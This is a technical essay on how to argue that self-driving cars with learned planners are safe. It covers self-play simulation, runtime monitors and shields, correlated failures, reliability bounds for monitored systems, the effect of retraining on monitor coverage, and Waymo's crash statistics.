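In self-play, one planner controls every road user, so the traffic becomes more capable as the planner does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow that simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour on one eight-processor machine. Their planner drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days and was trained without any human driving data. Each simulated driver had its own mix of reward weights, so some were cautious and others ran red lights. Up to 5% of the drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked without warning.

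The planner beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes based on Waymo recordings, a rate of about 0.4%. The team reviewed every collision and judged that the planner had caused and could have avoided only five.

In long simulated drives, the planner averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The team compares this with 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for US drivers, but the two figures measure different things. In the long drives, the same planner controlled all the traffic, with reward settings chosen to prioritise safety. The team had also reduced the random disturbances to the cars' motion.

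The Waymo scenes each cover less than 100 metres, so they total at most 4,400 kilometres, or one avoidable collision per 880 kilometres at best. This is not a road crash rate either, because the scenes include merges and difficult turns, and the simulated traffic sometimes behaved erratically. Still, the two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a safety case cannot use either without showing that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

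Sisask and colleagues followed the same approach but got much worse results. On CARLA's standard test routes, the planner of theirs that was better at completing routes scored 29 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The two planners collided with vehicles at similar rates, and most of the difference in score came from how well they obeyed traffic rules and followed routes. The comparison shows how much performance depends on scale and on details of the reward. It does not refute the Apple result, because Sisask and colleagues' network was a tenth of the size and had 57 years of simulated experience instead of 9,500.

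Other teams have tried to make the traffic more realistic. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars. Its simulated pedestrians therefore cannot step sideways off a kerb. SHRED gives each kind of road user its own movement, rewards and goals. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps.

Self-play can also produce driving that people find hard to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the planner for behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measured the effect of adding recorded human driving. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of human data cut the share of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Using 10,000 maps and no human data cut it to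 3.2%, so more varied maps reduced at-fault collisions far more than human data did.

### From the simulator to the road

A planner's simulated crash rate supports a claim about its crash rate on the road only if the simulator is accurate enough. Suppose that at each step, the simulator's probability for any possible next event differs from the real probability by at most δ. Over a drive of T steps, the planner's crash probability on the road then exceeds its simulated crash probability by at most Tδ.

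In the 100-second, 1,000-step drive used earlier, a human driver at 40 km/h has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a reported crash. To keep the simulator's error below one in a million, δ could be at most one in a billion. Nobody can measure human behaviour that precisely. The bound is a worst case, and many simulator errors don't affect crashes, but the developer has to show which ones are harmless.

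Some differences are easy to find. The Tartu planner steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress until the team varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration during training. Such variation makes a planner less dependent on one set of physics, but it covers only the differences that someone thought to vary.

Perception is harder to reproduce. Self-play simulators usually give the planner positions and speeds instead of images, because rendering images is slow. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) describes this trade-off and proposes fast, simplified camera views to address it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from images, but uses corrective imitation because reinforcement learning needs billions of steps. Sisask and colleagues gave their planner perfect information about nearby objects and accept that it would need training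 with hidden objects and detection errors before it could drive on a road. If every pedestrian appears in the simulator's object list, training does not teach the planner to slow down where perception might miss one.

Simulation is most useful for events too rare to test any other way. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 passes. The developer simulates 10,000 passes with a pedestrian stepping out every time, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them, or 0.2%. The estimated crash rate is 0.002 × 0.00001, or one in 50 million passes. Producing a single crash by simulating ordinary passes would take about 50 million runs.

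This method multiplies two numbers that need separate evidence. If pedestrians really step out three times as often as assumed, the crash rate is three times the estimate. If real pedestrians run and simulated ones walk, the 0.2% is wrong. The estimate also leaves out crashes caused by any event that nobody included, however common that event is on the road.

Waymo simulates variations of real scenes, for example by changing the weather or time of day, and has the surrounding traffic react to the car. Waymo argues that this reveals rare events before the fleet encounters them on the road. The argument is plausible, but Waymo's accounts give no figures for how closely simulated outcomes match real ones.

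### Constraints on the average

One way to avoid choosing a crash penalty is to set a limit on crashes instead. In constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm looks for the planner with

the highest expected reward, subject to expected crashes per mile ≤ d

A common method starts with a crash penalty, raises it while the planner crashes more often than d, and lowers it when the planner crashes less often. In the left-turn example, the developer would set d to the safety target of 1.9 crashes per million miles and let training adjust C. At Gigaflow's speed, a planner with that crash rate would crash about eight times an hour, which is enough to adjust the penalty slowly.

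Even if training finds a planner that meets the limit, the limit applies only to the average in the simulator. The planner could still crash on any particular drive, and it may exceed the limit during training. The average can also hide a high risk to one group, as with the hypothetical fleet that failed to recognise people in wheelchairs, unless the developer sets a separate limit for that group. Lu and colleagues suggested explicit safety constraints as future work but did not test them.

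### Shields and errors in their model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that blocks individual actions. The shield is built from a precise safety rule and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. As in Simplex, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a situation where the system cannot keep obeying the rule.

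Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds and can let in 2 litres a second, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres to prevent an overflow. They prove that the system never breaks the rule, whatever the learned part has learned, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only when this is necessary under the model.

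On the road, the condition about the model is the weak point. Suppose a left turn takes four seconds and, in the shield's model, oncoming cars travel at no more than 15 metres per second. The shield will allow the turn if the nearest oncoming car is at least 60 metres away. But a car 62 metres away travelling at 20 metres per second arrives after 3.1 seconds, while the robotaxi is still in its path. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover this case because the car exceeds the model's maximum speed.

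A planner trained to make progress is especially vulnerable to such an error because it is rewarded for using every gap the shield allows. If human drivers usually leave 90 metres, a planner that imitates them would clear the same fast car by half a second.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, once the environment does something the model excludes, the shield permits every action from then on, because the algorithm counts the game as won. A developer therefore needs a separate check for such events and a response to them, such as slowing down.

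To allow for some uncertainty in the model, *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact probabilities with ranges and calculates the highest risk that any values in those ranges would give. The paper proves that the resulting monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations, provided the real system lies within the ranges. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the real system but also cause more false interventions. Engineers must still list the possible situations and the transitions between them, so an event they leave out has no range. The method is general and was not developed for driving.

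### Predicting failure from the planner's own estimates

Failure predictors do not need a model of the road. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitors an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the total reward it will collect after each possible action. The monitor rounds these values and groups situations whose rounded values match, which reduced 115,730 situations to 136 groups in a highway simulation. A classifier then learns from test runs which groups tend to appear before a crash, and raises an alarm when, by its estimate, the probability of a crash could plausibly be above 50%.

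The highway agent had five actions, such as braking or moving left, and crashed in 59 of 1,000 test runs. SMARLA predicted 40 of those crashes and raised 46 false alarms. Its correct predictions came about three steps before the crash on average, and one step before in the shortest case. In two simpler control problems, it predicted every failure.

Even if a fallback prevented all 40 predicted crashes, coverage would be 68%, far below the 99.9% in the earlier examples. More than half of the alarms were false, and that share would be larger for a planner that crashed less often. The method also works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions and produce Q-values.

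Q-values depend on the reward, so they can share its errors. The Tartu planner received no red-light penalty for using the oncoming lane to drive around a red light. Its Q-values for that maneuver might be much like those for ordinary driving, so a monitor that relies on Q-values would have little to detect. SMARLA therefore provides a measured detection rate for one agent in one simulator, but no guarantee.

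### Training with the monitor or adding it later

A developer can switch the monitor on during training or add it to a finished planner. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that using a shield during training affects what the planner learns. If the shield removes unsafe actions before the planner chooses, the planner never tries them and learns nothing about their consequences. If the shield instead replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, the training algorithm can penalize the original choice, which discourages unsafe choices but may not eliminate them. Alternatively, the algorithm can give the unsafe choice the reward that the safe replacement earned, in which case training does not discourage the unsafe choice.

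In each case, the shield has to stay on after training. This is a serious limitation for a car, because the shield may fail when perception misses a person. The planner then has to brake without the shield in a situation where it may never have needed to brake on its own.

The evidence for such reliance comes from small simulated problems, not from driving. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid-world agent that has to avoid an adversary, and presents it as an advantage that the shield frees the agent from having to discover how. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents whose shield was gradually removed during training earned about as much reward as agents that kept theirs. This suggests that a developer can reduce reliance, but only the agents that kept their shield always obeyed the safety rule.

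Adding the monitor after training avoids this reliance, because the planner had to learn to avoid crashes by itself. But the planner may often propose actions that the monitor rejects, and each rejection can cause an abrupt manoeuvre. In *ADReFT*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to make these interventions milder. They first trained a monitor on the failures of two existing driving systems, with hard braking as the response. They then used reinforcement learning to adapt the response to the situation, without changing the original systems.

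In the CARLA simulator, this prevented 85% of collisions for one system and 76% for the other. The best rule-based alternative had a prevention rate 30 to 36 percentage points lower and intervened more strongly. The test used 400 collision cases and 400 successful ones, all with perfect perception, so it shows how well a later addition can correct bad decisions, but not whether it can help when the system fails to detect a pedestrian.

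For a driverless car, it is probably safer to train the planner first without the monitor, using its own penalties for crashes and near misses. The developer can then train it further with a stricter monitor than the one in the car. In the left-turn example, a monitor that requires 80 metres in training and 60 on the road would leave the planner a margin for faster traffic. This recommendation is based on how the methods work and still needs to be tested in driving. The developer should also test the planner with the monitor switched off, and repeat the test after every retraining, because once the planner learns to avoid the errors the monitor catches, most of its remaining errors may be ones the monitor misses.

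## Calculating the safety of a learned component with its monitor

Suppose a planner makes a hazardous error once in 10,000 hours of driving, and in tests its monitor and fallback failed to handle one such error in 100. Multiplying the two gives the rate of errors that get through:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 hours

This calculation is tempting because it requires far less testing. By the earlier formula, 30,000 hours without an error from the component and 300 errors handled by the monitor would support the two figures, whereas testing the whole car directly would take 3 million hours.

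This calculation is correct only if the miss rate applies to the errors this planner makes. Suppose nine in ten of the test errors were easy to catch, such as driving towards a stopped bus in daylight, and the monitor caught them all. The rest involved darkness, rain or half-hidden people, and the monitor missed one in ten of those, so its overall miss rate was 1 in 100. But a well-trained planner rarely makes the easy errors. If all its remaining errors occur in the hard cases, the right miss rate is 1 in 10, and the monitor misses an error every 100,000 hours, ten times as often as the developer calculated.

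### Why hard situations defeat both parts

Some situations are difficult for almost any system. If one component fails, the situation is more likely to be a difficult one, so the other component is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula for two components, A and B. Let θA and θB be their chances of failing in a given situation, and pA and pB the averages over all situations. Then

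P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two components tend to have trouble with the same situations.

Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and a learned component and its monitor each fail in 1 in 10 of those and never in the others. Both then fail together in 1 in 10,000 situations (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). That is 100 times as often as the 1 in a million found by multiplying their individual failure rates of 1 in 1,000, even though the two share no parts and neither affects the other.

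The covariance can also be negative if situations that are hard for one component are easy for the other. Darkness impairs a camera but not lidar, which is a good reason to use both. Heavy spray can impair both sensors. Common-cause failures raise the joint failure rate further, for example when both components lose the same power supply, use the same wrong map or learn from the same mislabelled images.

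Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. According to Littlewood and Rushby, careful experiments showed that engineers cannot assume this. They caution that a second, different system can still be useful. Airbus flight-control software uses such diversity and has flown a very large number of hours, apparently without a critical failure in the diverse parts. Diversity helps on average, but the average is not enough to determine how much it helps a particular car.

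Joint failures do not necessarily account for most of the risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car whose planner is at least as likely to fail after a perception failure as after a correct detection. With the model's chosen values, joint failures were much less common than planner failures after a correct detection, because perception failures were rare. A developer would have to measure those values on a real car.

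### When error falls with the square

Mobileye claims that the combined error of Primary-Guardian-Fallback is on the order of ε². This follows from listing the cases if each of the three systems is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others.

| Primary | Guardian | Car uses | Chance of this case and a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Primary | 0 |
| Right | Wrong, so it rejects | Fallback | (1 − ε) × ε × ε |
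| Wrong | Right, so it rejects | Fallback | ε × (1 − ε) × ε |
| Wrong | Wrong, so it accepts | Primary | ε × ε |

The last column adds up to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is also the error rate of a majority vote among three systems. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the combined output is wrong about 3 times in a million.

Suppose instead that all the errors fall in the hard 1% of situations, where each system is wrong one time in ten. The combined output is then wrong in 2.8% of the hard situations, or 2.8 in 10,000 overall. Using three systems instead of one therefore reduces the error rate by a factor of less than four, while the formula gives a factor of more than 300.

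A common cause of failure also reduces the benefit of improving the systems. If one in 20 of each system's failures comes from an event that defeats all three, these events alone cause 5 wrong outputs in 100,000. Cutting every system's failure rate tenfold then cuts the car's error rate only about tenfold. If the systems failed independently, the car's error rate would depend on the square of their failure rate and would fall a hundredfold.

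Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also use the square to argue for training a separate system on each type of sensor. In their mathematical problem, two inputs are easy to learn from, like radar and lidar, and one is hard, like a camera. Training separate systems and taking a majority vote easily reaches an error on the order of ε². A single network trained on all the inputs stays at an error of ε for a very long time, because it relies on the easy inputs and is slow to learn from the hard one. This result supports separate training, but the problem assumes that sensor errors are independent, so it is not evidence that real sensors fail independently.

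Separate perception channels are attractive in practice because they need less validation data. In *True Redundancy*, Mobileye estimates that a car with one fused picture of the road needs hundreds of millions of hours of data after each software update, while separate camera and radar-lidar channels need only tens of thousands. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), writing for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, calculates that if each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000). Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours of human driving makes it 2,000 times safer.

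Even if failures are independent, this result depends on how long each one lasts. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and stays failed for τ hours, the failures overlap at a rate of 2τ × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Weast's answer is right if failures last half an hour. One-second failures would overlap far less often, but ten-hour failures, such as those caused by mud covering a sensor, would reduce the average time between joint failures to 5 million hours.

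Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume independence, only that the chance of a joint failure is at most c times the product of the separate failure chances. This weaker condition is more realistic, and it still greatly reduces the validation needed if c is small. In the example with 1% hard situations, however, c is 100. The developer also has to observe joint failures to find c, and Butler and Finelli objected that these are too rare to observe in tests.

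### A bound that allows for dependent failures

Littlewood and Rushby's alternative came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. That system is simple enough that an engineer might plausibly claim it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously however long it operates.

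Nobody can be certain that the simple system is perfect, so we give that claim a probability. Let pA be the probability that the main system fails when needed, and pB the probability that the simple system is imperfect.

1. The plant is in danger only if both systems fail.
2. A perfect system never fails, so both can fail only if the simple one is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails every time the main system does.
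4. The chance of danger is then at most the chance that the main system fails and the simple one is imperfect, which is pA × pB.

The multiplication in the last step is valid because imperfection is a fixed property of a design. A wet night makes a planner more likely to fail but does not make the monitor's design more likely to contain a fault. The proof does not need to assume that failures are independent, because step 3 already assumes the worst possible dependence.

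For a system that runs continuously under a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby derive

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

where F is the main system's rate of dangerous failures, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. With F at one in 10,000 hours, P at 1 in 1,000 and nothing shared, the bound is one in 10 million hours. If every undetected failure killed one person, that would equal the EU's indicative figure.

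The bound averages over the possibility that the monitor is perfect and misses nothing, and the possibility that it is imperfect, in which case the only guarantee is that undetected failures are no more frequent than the planner's errors, one in 10,000 hours. Every car in a fleet carries the same monitor, so an imperfect one would affect the whole fleet. A regulator might reasonably give a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fleet more weight than the average does.

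### The evidence for a perfect monitor

Littlewood and Rushby look for four things to support a low P: a formal specification of the safety property, good reasons to think that the specification captures what matters, a proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures. They consider a P between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection, and the developer must then replace the monitor instead of repairing it.

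The assessor's doubts about the two systems may still be linked. If the main system fails in tests, the assessor might suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so doubt the simple system as well. For systems like Sizewell B, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for faults common to both, giving a bound of about C + pA × pB. With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each would make their product 1 in 100 million, but the bound would only fall to about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends 1 in 100,000 as the lowest value an assessor should claim for common-cause faults.

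Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor can avoid the worst of this problem because it checks a different kind of requirement. The main software follows detailed instructions about what to do, while the monitor should check a property taken directly from the safety case. They illustrate the difference with an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty. A separate computer monitored low fuel levels, but the warning system used its output only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that monitoring how the fuel was distributed between tanks would have given an earlier alarm, with little risk of false ones.

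### Where the bound fails in a car

A learned monitor gets no credit under this bound, because its developers have usually measured its errors and so know that it is imperfect. The monitor that Vardal and colleagues trained to judge haze and blur was right 92% of the time, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and F × P equals F. Such a monitor may still prevent many crashes, but the developer has to show this by measuring its coverage, which raises the problem of hard situations again.

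Shared perception has a similar effect through M. Suppose the planner and a proven trajectory checker use the same list of detected objects, and the list omits a dangerous object once in 100,000 hours. Even if the checker's formula is perfect, so that P is zero, the bound is still one in 100,000 hours.

A second perception channel reduces M, but "no obstacle detected" can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Littlewood and Rushby therefore do not treat the match between a monitored property and the real event as possibly perfect. The developer has to measure that match as a reliability. Within the conditions of its proof, the lidar detector in Perception Simplex comes closest to a possibly perfect monitor, but those conditions exclude heavy rain and people walking into the car's path.

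The car also needs a fallback that works. A reactor has a safe state, and either protection system can put it there. In the monitored version, Littlewood and Rushby assume that some larger system deals with the alarm. For a car, the developer has to add the chance q that the fallback fails after a correct alarm:

rate of unhandled errors ≤ M + F × (P + q)

With F at one in 10,000 hours, P at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 100, the rate is about one in 900,000 hours even if M is zero, and almost all of it comes from the fallback. The developer should also measure q on the planner's own errors, because a car that has entered a bend too fast may be impossible to recover by the time the monitor raises a correct alarm.

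### Adding false interventions

Littlewood and Rushby treat false alarms as a second type of failure, with its own cost:

risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F₂ × P₂)

The first term covers undetected failures, each with cost c₁. In the second, c₂ is the cost of a false alarm, P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, F₂ is its false-alarm rate if it is imperfect, and M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared parts. The planner does not appear in the second term because only the monitor can raise an alarm. Unless c₂ is small or false alarms are very rare, the developer also needs strong evidence that P₂ is low. Littlewood and Rushby mention a value of one in a million.

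No practical trajectory checker could meet that requirement. Some false interventions are certain, so P₂ is 1 and only their rate and consequences matter. The checker in the earlier example had a false intervention about every 28 hours. If one in 100,000 of these caused a crash, the monitor would cause a crash about every 2.8 million hours. In the example where undetected errors occurred once in 10 million hours, the monitor would cause more than three times as many crashes as it failed to prevent.

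A monitor's false alarm can be dangerous at the wrong moment, as an airline incident in 1997 showed. An Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. As specified, a monitor on the aircraft treated such rates as impossible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. A car monitor that treats extreme sideways motion as a sensor fault could raise a similar false alarm in a skid.

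### Quasi-perfect monitors

Testing gives weak support to a claim that a monitor is perfect, because a long run without failure fits a monitor with a tiny failure probability just as well as a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that an assessor with limited prior beliefs may become no more confident in perfection even after an endless run of successful tests.

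They therefore ask for less. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure when needed is at most some very small ε. A reactor protection system that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, for example, needs an ε of about 1 in 10,000 to have a 99% chance of never failing. If pB is now the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

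If the simple channel is quasi-perfect, the pair cannot fail more often than that channel does, which gives the first term. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues again assume that the simple channel fails whenever the main channel does. Setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

This claim grows stronger with testing. For ε of one in a million, the table gives upper limits on the chance that a channel is not quasi-perfect after a run of tests without failure. The limits hold with at least 90% confidence.

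| Tests without failure | If the chance of perfection was at least 22% | If it was at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

The inputs are illustrative. The 22% is loosely based on an experiment in which 6 of 27 versions of a program never failed. Most of the improvement comes only once the number of tests is well above 1/ε, because a channel that fails once in a million demands will usually pass 100,000 tests. Simulation can run 10 million tests, but the tests have to represent the demands the monitor will receive on the road.

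Small doubts can also dominate the result. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the main channel fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the other channel has less than a 1 in 100 chance of not being quasi-perfect. The upper limit on the average failure probability is then about 5%, because the remaining 5% doubt leaves open the possibility that the system always fails. If the assessor is also certain that the two probabilities are at most 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the limit falls to about 5 in a million.

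Unlike a perfect monitor, which catches every dangerous error whichever planner makes it, a quasi-perfect monitor has a low failure rate only for a particular mix of situations. In a car, the planner's own errors determine when the monitor has to act, so retraining a learned planner can change that mix and make earlier tests of the monitor unrepresentative.

### When more training makes the car less safe

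Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this happens. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. One network did everything from perception to steering. The monitor used lidar and had no learned components. It tracked objects between successive measurements, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car came too close to an object to stop in time.

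Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The team first ran each controller without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, and recorded every action. They then replayed the recording with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car enough that it never met the same hazard, leaving it unclear whether the monitor would have prevented the crash.

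The table gives the results with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Training stage | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's crashes without the monitor fell by 26%, but crashes with the monitor rose by 18%, even though the monitor had not changed. The controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor used to prevent, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained.

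The same comparison at the other traffic levels gives the same pattern.

| Traffic | Change in controller's own crashes | Coverage, stage 2 to stage 5 | Change in crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | −42% | 76% to 57% | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | −33% | 73% to 54% | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | −26% | 75% to 60% | +18% |
| Twice both | −26% | 74% to 60% | +14% |

A developer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still applied at stage 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

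The monitor still helped at every stage, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. The fall in coverage is too large to be due to chance, but the 4% rise at the easiest level could be, because each controller had at most 600 crashes at each level.

A car can become safer even if its monitor's coverage falls. Suppose a planner makes 90 easy errors and 10 hard ones in some period, and the monitor misses 1% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, or about 5.9 errors in total. If training cuts the easy errors to 9 but doesn't change the number of hard ones, coverage falls from 94% to 73%, but the monitor misses only 5.1 errors, so the car is safer. If the hard errors also rise from 10 to 14, the planner still makes 77% fewer errors overall, but the monitor misses 7.1, more than before training. In Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, the crashes that the monitor could not prevent became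 more frequent per kilometre between stages 2 and 5, as in this last case.

Terrosi and colleagues do not propose their numbers for real vehicles. Without the monitor, their cars crashed about once every one to three kilometres, far more often than any car on the road. The experiment proves that such surprises can happen, so a safety case cannot simply assume that they don't, but it does not establish whether they are common or rare in practice.

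A monitor could also perform worse in reality than in the experiment, because the replay method did not let false alarms cause crashes. The monitor raised a false alarm in roughly 0.4% to 1% of the safe moments it assessed, or about one every 10 to 25 seconds at the simulator's ten steps a second. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a better controller could make this problem worse by learning bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard.

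They leave open whether training on the monitor's alarms would reduce its coverage further. This could plausibly happen with imitation learning as well as reinforcement learning. If a developer trains the planner on the right responses to scenes in which the monitor intervened, the planner improves most on the errors that the monitor already catches.

### What to measure after each retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the learned component and its monitor together after every change. Their experiment suggests a procedure.

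1. **Fix the combination.** Record the exact versions of perception, planner, monitor and fallback, and test them as one system. If the monitor shares a network with perception, retraining perception changes the monitor too.
2. **Run without the monitor.** Drive the new planner through both old and new scenarios, and record the rate, kind and severity of its hazardous errors.
3. **Replay those errors with the monitor and fallback on.** Measure coverage on the new planner's errors. Errors saved from the old version show only whether the monitor still catches those.
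4. **Run again from the start with the monitor free to act.** This reveals crashes caused by false interventions, which the replay leaves out.
5. **Compare the whole car.** Add the unhandled errors to the crashes caused by interventions, and compare the total with the target and with the previous version, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

The third step requires more simulated driving as the planner improves. In the earlier example, the developer needed 3,000 planner errors, all handled by the monitor and fallback, to support a claim of 99.9% coverage. If retraining halves the planner's error rate, finding 3,000 new errors takes twice as much simulated driving. The developer can look for them in hard scenarios, but must then weight each kind of error by how often it would occur on the road.

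Measuring coverage separately for each kind of error can give an early warning. If the monitor misses half of the errors involving partly hidden cyclists, and the new planner makes more of those errors, the developer can tell before running the full test that more crashes are likely. This works only if the errors within each kind stay about as hard for the monitor to catch as before, so it does not replace the new measurement.

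Some evidence remains valid after the learned component is retrained. A proof that the monitor's code meets its specification still holds if neither has changed, and so does the case that the monitor is perfect. If the monitor's coverage was only measured, the developer cannot reuse the old figure. Until there is a new figure, the only safe assumption is that the monitor misses every hazardous error.

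### Common causes across whole architectures

The same questions arise for complete vehicles. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a Level 4 car on highways. In the model, components fail at constant rates and are not repaired. A failed driving channel either goes silent or produces unsafe commands, and a failed checker may accept a bad path or reject a good one. If no usable output remains, the car attempts a stop it planned in advance.

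In the main comparison, 12.5% of complex component failures had a common cause that disabled two or more of these components at once. A failed component behaved incorrectly instead of going silent 30% of the time, and the planned stop succeeded 85% of the time. The table summarises the results for up to 35,000 hours of operation.

| Architecture | Avoiding unsafe outcomes | Ability to keep driving |
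|---|---|---|
| Main and fallback channels, each with its own checker | Best | Good |
| One checker for both channels | Second, and steady over time | Low, since it stops after any single failure |
| AD-EYE, which checks the main channel but not the fallback | Lower | Medium |
| Three driving channels and a vote, rare disagreement | Close to second at first, then declines | Best |
| Three driving channels and a vote, frequent disagreement | Worst | Worst |

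Designs that keep driving after a failure stay useful longer but risk a second failure. Over unlimited time, AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop, followed by the design with one checker for both channels. A robotaxi operator would normally repair a damaged car rather than run it indefinitely, so the results for shorter periods matter more.

Voting did badly when working channels disagreed frequently, because the car then had to rely on its imperfect planned stop. "Frequently" in the model means once in 10,000 hours. Learned planners could well disagree more often than that, since there may be several good paths round a parked van.

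Drago and colleagues then varied the share of failures with a common cause from 5% to 15%. The long-run chance of a safe ending barely changed, and the average time before the car stopped working increased, because they held the total failure rate constant, so more common-cause failures meant fewer independent ones. The result therefore does not show that common causes are harmless. The model also exempts the simple components that choose between channels from common-cause failure.

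The input values are preliminary estimates guided by an industry working group, and Drago and colleagues present the results as a comparison of designs, not predictions of real failure rates. The chance that the planned stop succeeds had the largest effect on the results for AD-EYE and for the design with one checker for both channels, so a developer choosing either should measure that chance first.

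The model covers only components that break and stay broken. It does not represent temporary errors, such as when a camera and a lidar both miss a person in heavy spray but may work perfectly a second later. To include such errors, a developer would need to measure how often each channel fails in the same difficult scenes, and repeat the measurement after retraining either one.

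## Comparing the argument with driverless operation

Models of component failure depend on estimated values, but a driverless fleet in operation gives direct evidence about the whole car. Waymo has published the largest such record. Its online safety hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than average local drivers would have had over the same distance.

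### Waymo's crash record

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. Waymo's own crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires, which include even minor contact.

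Both rates count every vehicle involved in a crash. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's per-vehicle rate with a per-crash rate for human drivers would almost double the robotaxis' apparent crash rate relative to that of humans.

The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

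| Outcome | Waymo, about | Expected at human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on three crashes. Waymo also leaves a crash out of that category until it has the police report, so the count could rise. With six crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 90%.

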